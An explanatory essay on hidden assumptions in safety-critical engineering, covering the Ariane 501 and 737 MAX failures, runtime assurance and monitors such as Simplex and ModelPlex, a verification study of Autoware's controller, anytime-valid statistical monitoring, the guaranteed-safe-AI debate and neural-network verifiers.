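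Simulations of the complete flight could also have exposed the error. The project originally planned to use the real navigation units in these simulations, but in 1992 it decided to replace them with software models. The engineers considered the units fully qualified already, the test electronics could not produce signals precise enough for judging the guidance software, and a model was needed to simulate failures of the units. Lions accepts these arguments as technically valid but sees a definite risk in treating the unit as validated by its own tests or by its use on Ariane 4. The simulations relied on the unit's earlier tests, which had not covered the new trajectory. A model that produces the outputs engineers expect can't reveal an unexpected error in the software it replaces.

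### Two copies of the same error

The rule that any error should shut down the processor came from the Ariane program's habit of considering only random hardware failures. If an error means that a component has broken, it makes sense to switch off that unit and use the healthy one. If, for example, each unit breaks down independently on one flight in 1,000, both break down on about one flight in a million, so adding the second unit makes a complete failure 1,000 times rarer.

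Suppose instead that one flight in 1,000 produces a value that the software can't handle. Both units run the same software on nearly the same measurements, so both fail on that flight and the second unit doesn't help. This is called a common-cause failure. The guarantee from redundancy assumes that failures are independent, but with identical software, every design error is present in both units. A second unit with different software would have helped only if its programmers had not made the same assumption about the trajectory.

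Both units were healthy when they shut down. Like the A300 display that reset itself during a real roll, they treated a true but unexpected value as a sign of a fault. The assumption had stopped holding while engineers were designing the rocket, but no alarm came until the flight, and the automatic shutdown that followed destroyed the mission. The error occurred in a function that the flight did not need, so the rest of the unit's calculations might well have remained usable. The Lions report recommends that sensors never stop sending their best available data, and that no software run in flight unless the flight needs it.

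### What MCAS did and how it grew

The 737 MAX is a derivative of the 737 NG (Next Generation) with larger engines. Boeing found during design that the engines and their housings pushed the nose up when the angle of attack was high. To counter this, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original version, which activated when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps retracted and either of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors read above a threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

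*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives a fuller account of how the software changed. It is the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Boeing first designed MCAS for tightening turns at high speed. Revision C of the MCAS requirements contained only high-speed values, as on a military tanker that already used a version of the system. During flight tests, Boeing found unacceptable behavior near the stall, and in Revision D it extended MCAS to low speeds. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The team's chair describes MCAS as having changed from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one.

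The system safety assessment stopped at Revision C. Boeing saw no need to revise the assessment for low speeds because it had judged high speed to be the critical case. According to the NTSB, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a simulator after the low-speed change in March 2016, and Boeing kept the same rating. However, the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any version after Revision C.

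### The pilot as a safety component

A functional hazard assessment lists the ways a function can fail and rates each one as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how reliable the equipment must be and what other protections it needs. Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest level. According to NTSB, its assessment relied on four assumptions:

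- Pilots readily recognize an uncommanded movement and can counter it with normal control inputs, without a special procedure.
- Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, for instance by re-trimming (resetting the stabilizer).
- Trained crews follow the emergency procedures they have memorized.

The safety guarantee therefore depended on how quickly and correctly pilots would respond. Under FAA guidance, test pilots were to allow a recognition time, often 1 second, and then a reaction time of 3 seconds before correcting a fault. Manufacturers used the same four seconds to predict what airline pilots would do. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, or 1.08 degrees in four seconds. Boeing expected a pilot to overcome that much movement without trouble.

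The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported these times. The 3-second figure dates from decades ago, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A test pilot also knows which fault is coming and how to respond, whereas an airline pilot on a routine flight doesn't expect one. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance suggests, even when they expected the event. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they could use the standard value without justifying it.

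Boeing's simulator tests also made the task easier. They moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate a cause such as a false angle-of-attack reading. In flight, that false reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing also concluded that several unintended activations were no worse than one, because the crew would restore the trim after each.

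### The accident flights

On October 29, 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After the crew retracted the flaps, the stabilizer moved nose-down for 10 seconds, or about 2.7 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second. More than 20 further nose-down inputs came later, over six minutes. The crew countered them with the trim switches but did not fully offset the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

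A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They countered several inputs before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain then switched off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew landed safely, but even their response did not match Boeing's assumptions.

On November 7, the FAA ordered operators to add information about this fault to the flight manual and told crews to respond by switching off the electric trim and leaving it off. This made the fault easier to identify, but safety still depended on the pilot acting in time. On March 10, 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the control column. The Joint Authorities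 Technical Review notes that turning the manual trim wheel takes more force as speed and mistrim increase. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was evidently on again, and another automatic nose-down input followed.

Three crews responded in three different ways, but the hazard rating was based on one assumed response. This doesn't show that the pilots performed badly, and the NTSB stressed that it did not analyze their actions in its recommendations.

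### Assumptions that nobody reviewed

Boeing's assumptions about how crews respond to a false angle-of-attack reading came from earlier programs. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing reused them without formal validation, and that MCAS made them invalid under certain conditions. Before MCAS, a false reading produced confusing alerts. On the MAX, it could also cause MCAS to move the stabilizer repeatedly, and the crew had to counter those movements while dealing with the alerts.

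The certification rules made this easy to miss. For a derivative aircraft, manufacturers had to assess each change and the areas it affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the 737 NG and adding MCAS did not affect them, so they fell outside this requirement even though they affected MCAS. The team therefore recommends that assessments also cover the areas that affect a change.

Boeing's analysis of combined failures had a similar gap. For the angle-of-attack system, it considered only the worst case, in which one sensor fails completely and the other gives a false reading. Because this case already had the highest rating, "catastrophic", Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. Boeing never separately analyzed the less severe case of one false reading, which occurred on both accident flights.

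Boeing also reused a probability from guidance written for a different purpose. For an MCAS failure with the more serious rating of "hazardous", the required probability was 10⁻⁷. Boeing multiplied the probability of the system failure by 10⁻³, a figure for the chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight envelope, so the system itself could have a failure probability as high as 10⁻⁴. The team thought the 10⁻³ figure was meant for choosing flight tests, and that manufacturers should not use it to show that a system is reliable enough.

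The records made it hard for outsiders to notice any of this. Boeing kept assumptions in documents called coordination sheets, separate from its requirements database, and had no clear process for checking that they stayed valid as the design changed. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment too late to influence the design, and the summary left out important assumptions. Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because the tanker already had it. In early 2016, around the time of Revision D, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft operating manual, so pilots did not know about the system whose failures they were expected to handle.

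### What changed before the MAX returned to service

The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, and approved its return in November 2020. The FAA (2020) lists the required changes. MCAS now uses both angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate on a false reading from one of them. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it stops while the pilot still has enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures and expanded pilot training.

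The FAA also required that after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The safety argument therefore no longer assumes a response time, so it doesn't need a better estimate than four seconds. When the FAA and Boeing reviewed the full, rewritten safety analysis, they found that safety had also depended on a timely pilot response after another, extremely unlikely computer failure. Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops the resulting false commands.

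Boeing intended every MAX to display an alert when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator. Without the indicator, pilots would have seen no alert even if the sensors disagreed. Boeing has since made the alert work on all MAX aircraft.

Comparing two sensors protects against a failure in one of them, but it would not detect the same false reading from both. The redesign also limits this risk by keeping the pilot able to control the aircraft after a mistaken activation.

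### Who knew, where it was written, and when to recheck

| | Ariane 501 | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The horizontal bias stays within the 16-bit limit | Pilots recognize and correct unintended MCAS activation within seconds |
| Who knew of it | Project partners at several contractual levels | Boeing's engineers, and the FAA only in part |
| Where it was written | In project documents, but not beside the code or as a restriction in the unit's specification | In coordination sheets outside the requirements database |
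| What should have led to a recheck | The decision to fly the unit on Ariane 5's trajectory | Connecting MCAS to the angle-of-attack sensors, and again extending it to low speeds |

In both cases some people knew the assumption, but the people who changed the vehicle had no reason to come across it. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the real system w changed while the abstract guarantee Ĝ stayed the same, and nothing prompted anyone to check whether A still held. A developer who updates a language model and keeps the old monitor is in a similar position.

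The assumption would have been much easier to check for Ariane 5 than for the 737 MAX. An engineer with the predicted trajectory could have calculated the horizontal bias and compared it with 32,767. Lions argues that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its operating limits, which would have exposed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. Lions also recommends identifying all implicit assumptions in the flight software and checking them against the restrictions on the equipment.

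No similar calculation exists for pilots. Their response depends on the person, their training, the other alerts and how surprised they are, so a check would require experiments with ordinary airline crews facing all the effects of the fault. Those experiments would give a range of response times, and the designer would still have to decide how slow a response the aircraft must tolerate. This is a good reason to do what the FAA eventually required and design the aircraft so that safety doesn't depend on how quickly the pilots respond.

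### Were these just ordinary failures of engineering and management?

The Lions report attributes the loss of Ariane 501 to "specification and design errors", and a feasible test would have caught them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing broke its own instructions by relying on pilots before trying to remove the hazard through design. MCAS also lacked common protections such as comparing sensors. There were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who approved designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, while Boeing's certification organization had about 1,500. These findings suggest that better engineering and management could have prevented all three losses.

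But both projects had involved a lot of ordinary diligence. Ariane 5's reviews dealt successfully with thousands of other problems, and the supplier of the navigation unit followed its specification. The FAA and Boeing followed the existing rules in deciding that the MAX did not need a new type certificate, the approval for a new design. Much of this work compared a product with its requirements, which can't reveal a false assumption that the requirements leave out. Rushby's argument about certified software applies here too. More reviewers doing the same work might well have missed the problem, while a written limit on the horizontal bias would have given them something to compare with Ariane 5's trajectory.

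This reply is stronger for Ariane than for the MAX. Boeing used its assumptions about pilots across all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance, so writing them down again would not have achieved much. Somebody had to question them, and existing studies gave reason to. It's also doubtful that the four-second figure was true even for earlier aircraft, but a slow response to a false angle-of-attack reading did less harm there. Management matters more in such a case, because challenging an accepted assumption takes time and money, and somebody needs the authority to insist on it.

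### Current guidance on pilot response

US rules now put more emphasis on assumptions in general. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect in September 2024, came with a new advisory circular, AC 25.1309-1B, which includes guidance on identifying and justifying the assumptions in a safety assessment. The circular responds to a recommendation the NTSB made in 2014, four years before the first MAX crash. In it, the NTSB also asked for a suitable degree of caution in the analysis or design. FAA's *Draft AC 25.1309-1B* (2022) already had a section on justifying assumptions, data sources and analytical techniques.

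The guidance on response times has been slower to change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA use scientific studies to set recognition and reaction times, and that manufacturers justify the times they use for each failure. Two circulars, AC 25-7D and AC 25.1329-1C, contain the guidance the team criticized. Both still appear in the FAA's undated list of current guidance, *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, but that list may be out of date because it also includes the predecessor of the 2024 system safety circular.

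Industry has done some of the work itself. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) reviewed the recommendations that followed the crashes, and two of the review's twelve topics were assumptions about crews and pilot response time. In December 2024, GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* published a method for predicting crew errors, and in December 2025 it published one for choosing representative pilots for certification tests. The second method addresses a weakness in the MAX program, where the test pilots did not resemble the pilots who would fly the aircraft.

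Research on alerts has also moved slowly. In 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop design standards for systems that help crews identify the most urgent action when several alerts sound at once. In October 2024, a human factors subcommittee advising the FAA (2024) was still urging it to start research on standards for advanced alerting systems, and expected that the work could take several years.

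## A proof about a driving model, checked while the vehicle drives

An engineer could have compared the assumption behind Ariane 5's navigation software with the planned trajectory once, before launch. A computer in a vehicle can make a similar comparison many times a second. Researchers on automated driving prove that a simplified model of a car has a safety property, then test at each step whether the real car's behavior still fits the model. The proof applies to the drive as long as it does, but the car needs another way to stay safe if the test fails.

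### Handing control to a verified backup

The usual fallback is a simple, verified controller kept ready to take over from a better but unverified one, an arrangement called the Simplex architecture. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way for factories and armed forces to upgrade control software without stopping the equipment, even if the new software contained errors. In the demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control software and inserted bugs. Their changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

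*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a control system with three parts. The advanced controller, which may be a neural network, does the normal work. The baseline controller is the verified backup. A decision module watches the system and switches to the backup if continuing with the advanced controller could soon cause an accident. It can't wait until the next state would be unsafe, because by then a moving vehicle may be unable to stop.

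Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, its backup can brake at 5 m/s², and the decision module runs every half second. Braking takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters, and the car can travel another 10 meters before the module runs again, so the module must switch to the backup while the obstacle is more than 50 meters away. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 2.5 m/s², stopping takes 80 meters. A car that starts braking 40 meters from the obstacle will hit it at about 14 m/s, even though the module and the backup worked as verified.

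The black-box version doesn't require verifying the backup in advance. At each step, the backup proposes a sequence of commands and the decision module simulates it. The module accepts the sequence only if it would keep the system safe indefinitely, for example by leaving a car parked at the roadside. Otherwise it uses the last sequence that passed. With this method, neural networks that had caused a collision on their own guided 15 simulated F-16s across a circle while keeping them at least 1,500 feet apart. The simulation still needs an accurate model of the aircraft, but Mehmood and colleagues don't consider this a heavy burden because conventional control theory needs one too.

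Engineers call the general pattern runtime assurance, and some military aircraft already use it. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System warns a pilot who is about to hit the ground and takes control if the pilot doesn't respond. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of NASA recommendations for civil aviation, Brat and Pai (2023) ask developers to verify that the actual operating conditions match those they assumed for the monitor and the fallback. Developers would do this before deployment, so it wouldn't reveal that a road had become wet during a drive.

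### Turning a proof into a test

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents a method for checking the model itself during operation. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares it with Simplex. Both use monitors that can trigger a fallback, but ModelPlex derives its monitors from the verified model by proof. Its monitors test compliance with the whole model, including the physics.

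Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The level is x, the maximum is m, and a controller chooses the flow f at least once every T seconds. The pipes can add or drain at most 1 liter per second. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the level always stays between 0 and m if the controller obeys the limit on f in the first line below. The test for an observed step, which took t seconds and ended at level x⁺, is

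−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T

x⁺ = x + f·t

x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t ≤ T

If the tank holds 99.5 liters, the limit is 100 liters and T is one second, the controller may add at most half a liter per second. The second line tests whether the water level changes as the model predicts. With 50 liters in the tank and a flow of 0.5 liters per second, the level after one second should be 50.5 liters. A reading of 50.9 would mean that something outside the model, perhaps a stuck valve, was filling the tank. Sensors are never exact, so a practical monitor must allow some margin around the predicted level.

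People make mistakes when they write such tests by hand, for example by checking x ≥ 0 only at the end of the step. ModelPlex instead starts from a formula that is true when at least one run of the model leads from the earlier observed state to the later one. Before the system operates, a theorem prover reduces this formula to arithmetic and proves that the model allows any step that passes. The monitor then only has to insert measured values. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors reveal only part of the state.

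Monitoring the safety condition directly would be simpler, but an alarm that sounds when the tank overflows comes too late. Monitoring the proof's invariant, a condition that the proof shows to hold after every step if it held before, has the same problem, because once the real system has violated the invariant, the fallback is no longer guaranteed to work.

ModelPlex therefore uses three monitors. A controller monitor tests each command before it takes effect and replaces any that the model does not allow. A model monitor tests whether the latest observed change fits the model, so it can detect a mismatch only after it has happened. A prediction monitor tests whether the current command would still be safe if the system deviated from the model by up to a stated amount before the next check.

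The method replaces the assumption that the model is right with the assumption that, for a fraction of a second, it will be wrong by no more than a certain amount. The new assumption is much easier to support, but the monitors can't confirm it in advance. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no guarantee is possible if the real system may be arbitrarily far from the model.

### What Ishii proved about Autoware's controller

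In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) applied this approach by hand to Autoware, an open-source driving system used in research and on real vehicles. Autoware's planner produces a trajectory as a series of waypoints, each with a position and a speed. Ishii studied the controller, which follows the waypoints by computing a steering angle and an acceleration about every 0.03 seconds.

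The full equations of motion contain trigonometric functions, which make proofs difficult in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover Ishii used. Ishii therefore proved the properties for a simpler model, adapted from earlier work on ground robots. It describes one target waypoint, x meters ahead of the car and y meters to its left. The car moves along an arc of curvature k (one divided by the radius) with acceleration a. The model leaves out Autoware's formulas for steering and speed and allows any k and a that satisfy certain conditions, so the proof covers every controller that meets those conditions.

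Ishii proved two properties. The safety property is that the car always stays within a margin ε of an arc to the waypoint, and that its speed is in the target range whenever it is within ε of the waypoint. The liveness property is that, as long as the car is moving and the waypoint is ahead, some sequence of accelerations will bring it within ε of the waypoint at a speed in that range. Neither property involves other vehicles or pedestrians, so a car could satisfy both and still hit a truck by accurately following a bad plan. Ishii leaves collision avoidance to future work.

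For the safety proof to carry over to a real run of the software, the run must satisfy three conditions:

- At the start, the car's position, speed and steering satisfy the proof's invariant.
- At every step, the steering leads close enough to the waypoint: |k|ε ≤ 1 and |k(x² + y² − ε²)/2 − y| < ε.
- At every step, the acceleration lies between −B and A, the speed will not become negative, and enough distance remains to reach the target speed.

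The arc through a waypoint 10 meters ahead and 1 meter to the left has curvature 2y/(x² + y²) = 0.0198. If the controller commands 0.015 instead, perhaps because it is already steering towards a later waypoint, the left side of the second inequality is 0.24. The steering condition then fails for ε = 0.2 meters but holds for ε = 0.4 meters.

Ishii set A and B to 1.5 m/s², above the controller's limit of 1 m/s², to cover most outliers in the recorded data. Ishii then tried 42 combinations of ε, from 0.025 to 1.6 meters, and the speed tolerance, from 0.1 to 3.2 meters per second, and looked for those where the conditions agreed best with whether the car reached its waypoint. The resulting figures therefore measure how accurately Autoware followed waypoints in these runs, and are not requirements set beforehand for the software to meet.

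### What the simulations found

Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, in two simulators. The simple one moves the car using "bicycle" equations, which treat it as having one front and one rear wheel. The proof also uses these equations. The other simulator, AWSIM, uses a physics engine and is more realistic. Ishii cut the recordings into overlapping windows, each following the car towards one waypoint, and applied the conditions afterwards. The check is fast enough to run during a drive, but it did not control anything in this study.

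| Outcome with tolerances of 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting condition failed | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| All conditions held, car reached the waypoint | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| A later condition failed, car reached the waypoint | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A later condition failed, car missed the waypoint | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| All conditions held, car missed the waypoint | 0.0% | 0.0% |

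The zeros in the last row held for every combination of tolerances. This result is evidence from testing. The proof does not imply it, because the proof establishes only that suitable accelerations exist, and Autoware might have chosen others. Roughly 1,500 AWSIM windows met all the conditions. If they were independent, they would rule out a miss rate above about 0.2 percent with 95 percent confidence, but they overlap and come from a single map, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

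When ε was tightened to 0.05 meters, the share of AWSIM windows that met every condition and reached the waypoint fell from 77.3 to 43.7 percent. When the speed tolerance was loosened to 3.2 meters per second, the share that reached the waypoint despite a failed condition rose from 1.2 to 6.4 percent. Ishii concludes that tolerances of 0.2 to 0.4 meters and 0.8 meters per second match Autoware's real accuracy. The range of tolerances that worked well was narrower in AWSIM.

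Planning or control failures left 19 tasks without recordings in AWSIM and 7 in the simple simulator. AWSIM runs tended to fail on turns with a radius under 5 meters, and Ishii could not determine why. Ishii argues that leaving out failed tasks doesn't threaten the findings. That is fair when the question is whether the vehicle reaches its waypoint in a window that passes. But 77.3 percent is probably too high as an estimate of how often Autoware stays within the verified model, because it leaves out the failed tasks.

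The conditions also never compare how the car moved between two samples with how the bicycle equations predict it would move. ModelPlex's model monitor would make that comparison. Without it, a car on ice could slide in a different direction while the controller kept computing a suitable arc from the car's latest position and the steering condition kept passing.

### When the simulator doesn't match the model

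Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, worked with a neural network that drives on a highway by braking, holding its speed or accelerating. They proved that on a single lane the car never hits the one in front, however long the trip, if every action satisfies a distance condition. The condition requires that the cars would not touch if both braked now, the front one as hard as it can and the rear one with the least braking power it can rely on. The proof covers any acceleration or braking by the front car within stated limits.

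Two methods protect the network. One replaces any forbidden action with braking. The other, a shield called Justified Speculative Control, picks the action that the network rates highest among those the proof allows. The shield normally includes a model monitor and restricts the network only while the surroundings behave as modeled. When they don't, the shield fails open, leaving the network free to take any action.

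In early experiments, the simulator diverged from the model so often that the monitor would have switched the shield off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore relaxed the monitor to test only whether the current positions and speeds satisfy the invariant. They also had to loosen the speed limits in that test, because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside them.

The proof works by induction, showing that if a state satisfies the invariant and the cars then move as the model allows, the next state satisfies the invariant too. The relaxed check still tests the state but no longer tests whether the cars move as the model allows, which the proof also requires. Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s with a gap of 10 meters, and the model assumes that each brakes at 5 m/s². Each would need 90 meters to stop, so the invariant holds. But if the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops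 in 56 meters, and the rear car will hit it even if the rear car brakes at once.

A full model check would report the hard braking at the next sample, while the relaxed one would report nothing until the distance condition failed. Neither could prevent this collision. But a full check could detect worn brakes during gentle braking, long before an emergency, which the relaxed check cannot do. Relaxing the monitor was still reasonable for the experiment, because otherwise the shield would have been off most of the time.

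When the front car made emergency stops, the unprotected network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs that started from states where braking could avoid a crash. With either form of protection, it never crashed. These runs don't measure any loss of safety from the relaxation, because the front car braked only in ways the model allows.

Prebet and colleagues trace several mismatches to the simulator. With its default settings, the "brake" action only lowers a target speed, so a car driving at 10 with a target of 20 would still speed up, because its new target would be 15. They instead trained a network with direct control of the brakes, then a second one on more emergency stops. The second network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but a verifier found 11,059 input regions where its actions broke the safety condition, and simulations started from those regions produced thousands of crashes.

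In 221 cases, the car crashed even when it braked fully, which the proof rules out. The simulator caused these crashes by advancing time in coarse steps, and they disappeared when the steps were finer. Prebet and colleagues acknowledge that they always treated the model as correct and the simulator as wrong, and that this won't always be justified. A mismatch between the two doesn't show which is closer to a real road.

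### Testing a model that predicts only probabilities

ModelPlex can give a yes-or-no answer for each step because its models either allow a step or forbid it. A single surprising observation rarely contradicts a model that gives probabilities. Repeating an ordinary statistical test doesn't solve this, because false alarms accumulate. If each test has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, 100 independent tests have a 63 percent chance of at least one.

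*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) uses sequential testing and treats the model as the null hypothesis, the claim that stands until the data provide enough evidence against it. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and, after each step, multiplies it by a nonnegative factor that depends on what happened. The factor's expected value must be at most 1 under every probability the model allows. The score behaves like the wealth of a gambler who bets against the model at odds that are fair if the model is right.

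Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however long it lasts. If the model is right, the chance that the score ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c. To see why, suppose the gambler stops betting when their wealth reaches 100. Since no bet has a positive expected gain, the expected final wealth is at most 1. If the chance of reaching 100 is p, the expected final wealth is at least 100p, so p is at most 1/100.

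Suppose a model allows a violation, such as a position error above some tolerance, in at most 1 percent of steps. The monitor multiplies the score by 10.9 after a violation and by 0.9 otherwise, and sounds the alarm at 100. At a violation rate of exactly 1 percent, the expected factor is

0.01 × 10.9 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.109 + 0.891 = 1

At lower rates it is below 1. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1 percent.

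The delay depends on the true violation rate q. On average, the logarithm of the score changes per step by

g = q · ln 10.9 + (1 − q) · ln 0.9

If g is positive, the score reaches 100 after about ln(100)/g steps. At a true rate of 10 percent, g is 0.144, so this takes about 32 steps. With this bet, the score tends to grow only if the true rate is above about 4.2 percent. At 2 percent, g is negative and the score tends towards zero, so the alarm will probably never sound, although violations are twice as frequent as the model allows.

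A more cautious bet multiplies the score by 2 after a violation and by 98/99 otherwise. It is also fair at 1 percent and can detect a rate of 2 percent, but it is slower to detect a problem when violations are common. The monitor can track both scores and use their average, which obeys the same false-alarm bound.

| True violation rate | Factors 10.9 and 0.9 | Factors 2 and 98/99 | Average of both scores |
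|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Usually no alarm | 1,180 steps | 1,350 steps |
| 5% | 240 steps | 180 steps | 210 steps |
| 10% | 32 steps | 77 steps | 37 steps |
| 20% | 12 steps | 35 steps | 13 steps |

These delays apply if the model is wrong from the first step. After 100 steps without a violation, the score that uses factors of 10.9 and 0.9 has fallen to about 0.00003. If the true rate then jumps to 10 percent, the alarm takes about 105 steps instead of 32. Restarting the score at 1 from time to time would shorten this delay, but each restart creates a new chance of a false alarm, so the 1 percent bound would no longer cover the whole run.

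Kurečka and colleagues average over 300 bets and let the monitor use selected information about each step. To show why the choice of information matters, they use an agent that moves left and right along a line of 13 cells. The model gives each move a 65 to 85 percent chance of success, but an unmodeled wind raises the chance to 95 percent for moves to the right and lowers it to 55 percent for moves to the left. When the agent mostly tried to go left, a monitor that learned about each cell and move separately needed about 2,100 steps to detect the wind, while one that used the agent's position needed about 350. A third monitor used only the probability the model had assigned to each outcome. It can't detect the wind if the agent moves left and right equally often, because the errors in the two directions cancel out.

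In all their 148 test cases where the environment matched the model, the false-alarm rate stayed below the chosen limit of 5 percent. Ville's inequality does not limit missed alarms, which they measured in the mismatched cases by comparing the monitors with an ideal one that knew the true probabilities. Their own general-purpose monitor missed 5.0 percent of the runs in which the ideal monitor raised an alarm, and the one that learned each transition separately missed 21.5 percent.

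### Guarantees relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes making guarantees of this kind a basis for AI safety in general. In its framework, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Autoware's controller is a small example, with the arc model as the world model and KeYmaera X as the verifier.

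Critics object that nobody can validate such a model for the open world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols rather than to physical things, and that the most worrying threats from AI involve systems too complex to model well enough for strong guarantees. Better theorem provers don't solve this problem, because the weak point is how well the model matches the world.

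One reply is that a world model only has to include what actually happens among the possibilities it allows, not predict it exactly, as long as the proof covers all of those possibilities. Prebet and colleagues, for example, allow the front car any acceleration within limits. But the more a model allows, the weaker the conclusions it supports. A model that allows everything is certain to be true, but nothing useful can be proved from it. If the front car could stop instantly, a car following at 30 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² would need a gap of more than 90 meters.

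A second reply is to make guarantees only for narrow tasks, where good models exist, and to monitor whether the model holds during operation. This works best if violations are observable, the system has time to react and a safe fallback exists. A car can often brake, but if an AI system designs a molecule or gives advice, the harm may come months later in a place that isn't monitored, and there may be no safe fallback. The disagreement is therefore partly about which uses of AI are enough like driving for this approach to work.

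Researchers in 2026 mostly accept the critics' premise but still pursue the approach. Kurečka and colleagues cite Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal and say that building models of complex domains is inevitably error-prone. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda by 14 specialists, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want explicit world models to link neural perception with formal reasoning. They warn that the link between observations and the model's concepts is often incomplete in open-world settings, and that better perception alone can't remove the uncertainty. They would have a component report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, and would put a Simplex layer with a verified controller beneath the whole system.

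These are still plans and small demonstrations. Ishii's study covers one part of a driving system, in simulation and without other traffic. It supports the claim that engineers can measure how often real software stays within a verified model, but gives much less support to the hope that a world model could cover everything a capable AI system might affect.

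## Neural-network verifiers and the arithmetic of real hardware

A proof about driving needs a simplified model because nobody can write down everything on a road. Most neural-network verifiers also use a simplified model, even though a network can be written down completely as a list of numbers and a recipe for combining them. These programs try to prove a property of a network for a whole range of inputs, and they treat its calculations as exact, while real hardware rounds the result of almost every operation. The rounding errors are usually tiny, but researchers have found networks and images for which they make the proof wrong.

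### What a verifier proves

The usual property is robustness. A network is robust at an input x, within a distance ε, if every input in that range gets the same class as x:

for all x′: ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ class(x′) = class(x)

For an image, the distance may be the largest change to any one pixel or the Euclidean distance over all pixels. A network can be robust and still wrong, for example if it classifies a 7 as a 1 and does the same for every image within the allowed distance.

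One way to prove robustness is to calculate interval bounds. Take a network with two inputs and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The network outputs class A if h₁ is larger than h₂, and class B otherwise. At the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 1.0 and h₂ is 0.2, so it outputs A with a margin of 0.8.

If each input can change by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Their sum is at least 0.8 and their difference at most 0.4, so the margin is at least 0.4. We can therefore prove with a few additions that the network chooses A for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

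If each input can change by up to 0.25, the same method gives h₁ ≥ 0.5 and h₂ ≤ 0.7. The margin could then be as low as −0.2, so the proof fails. The network is still robust, because h₁ is smallest when x₁ is low and h₂ is largest when x₁ is high, and x₁ can't be both. A complete verifier, which can always decide whether the property holds, avoids this problem by splitting the inputs into cases. When x₁ ≥ x₂, the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.3. When x₁ < x₂, h₂ is zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.5. Each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so complete verifiers are slow on large networks.

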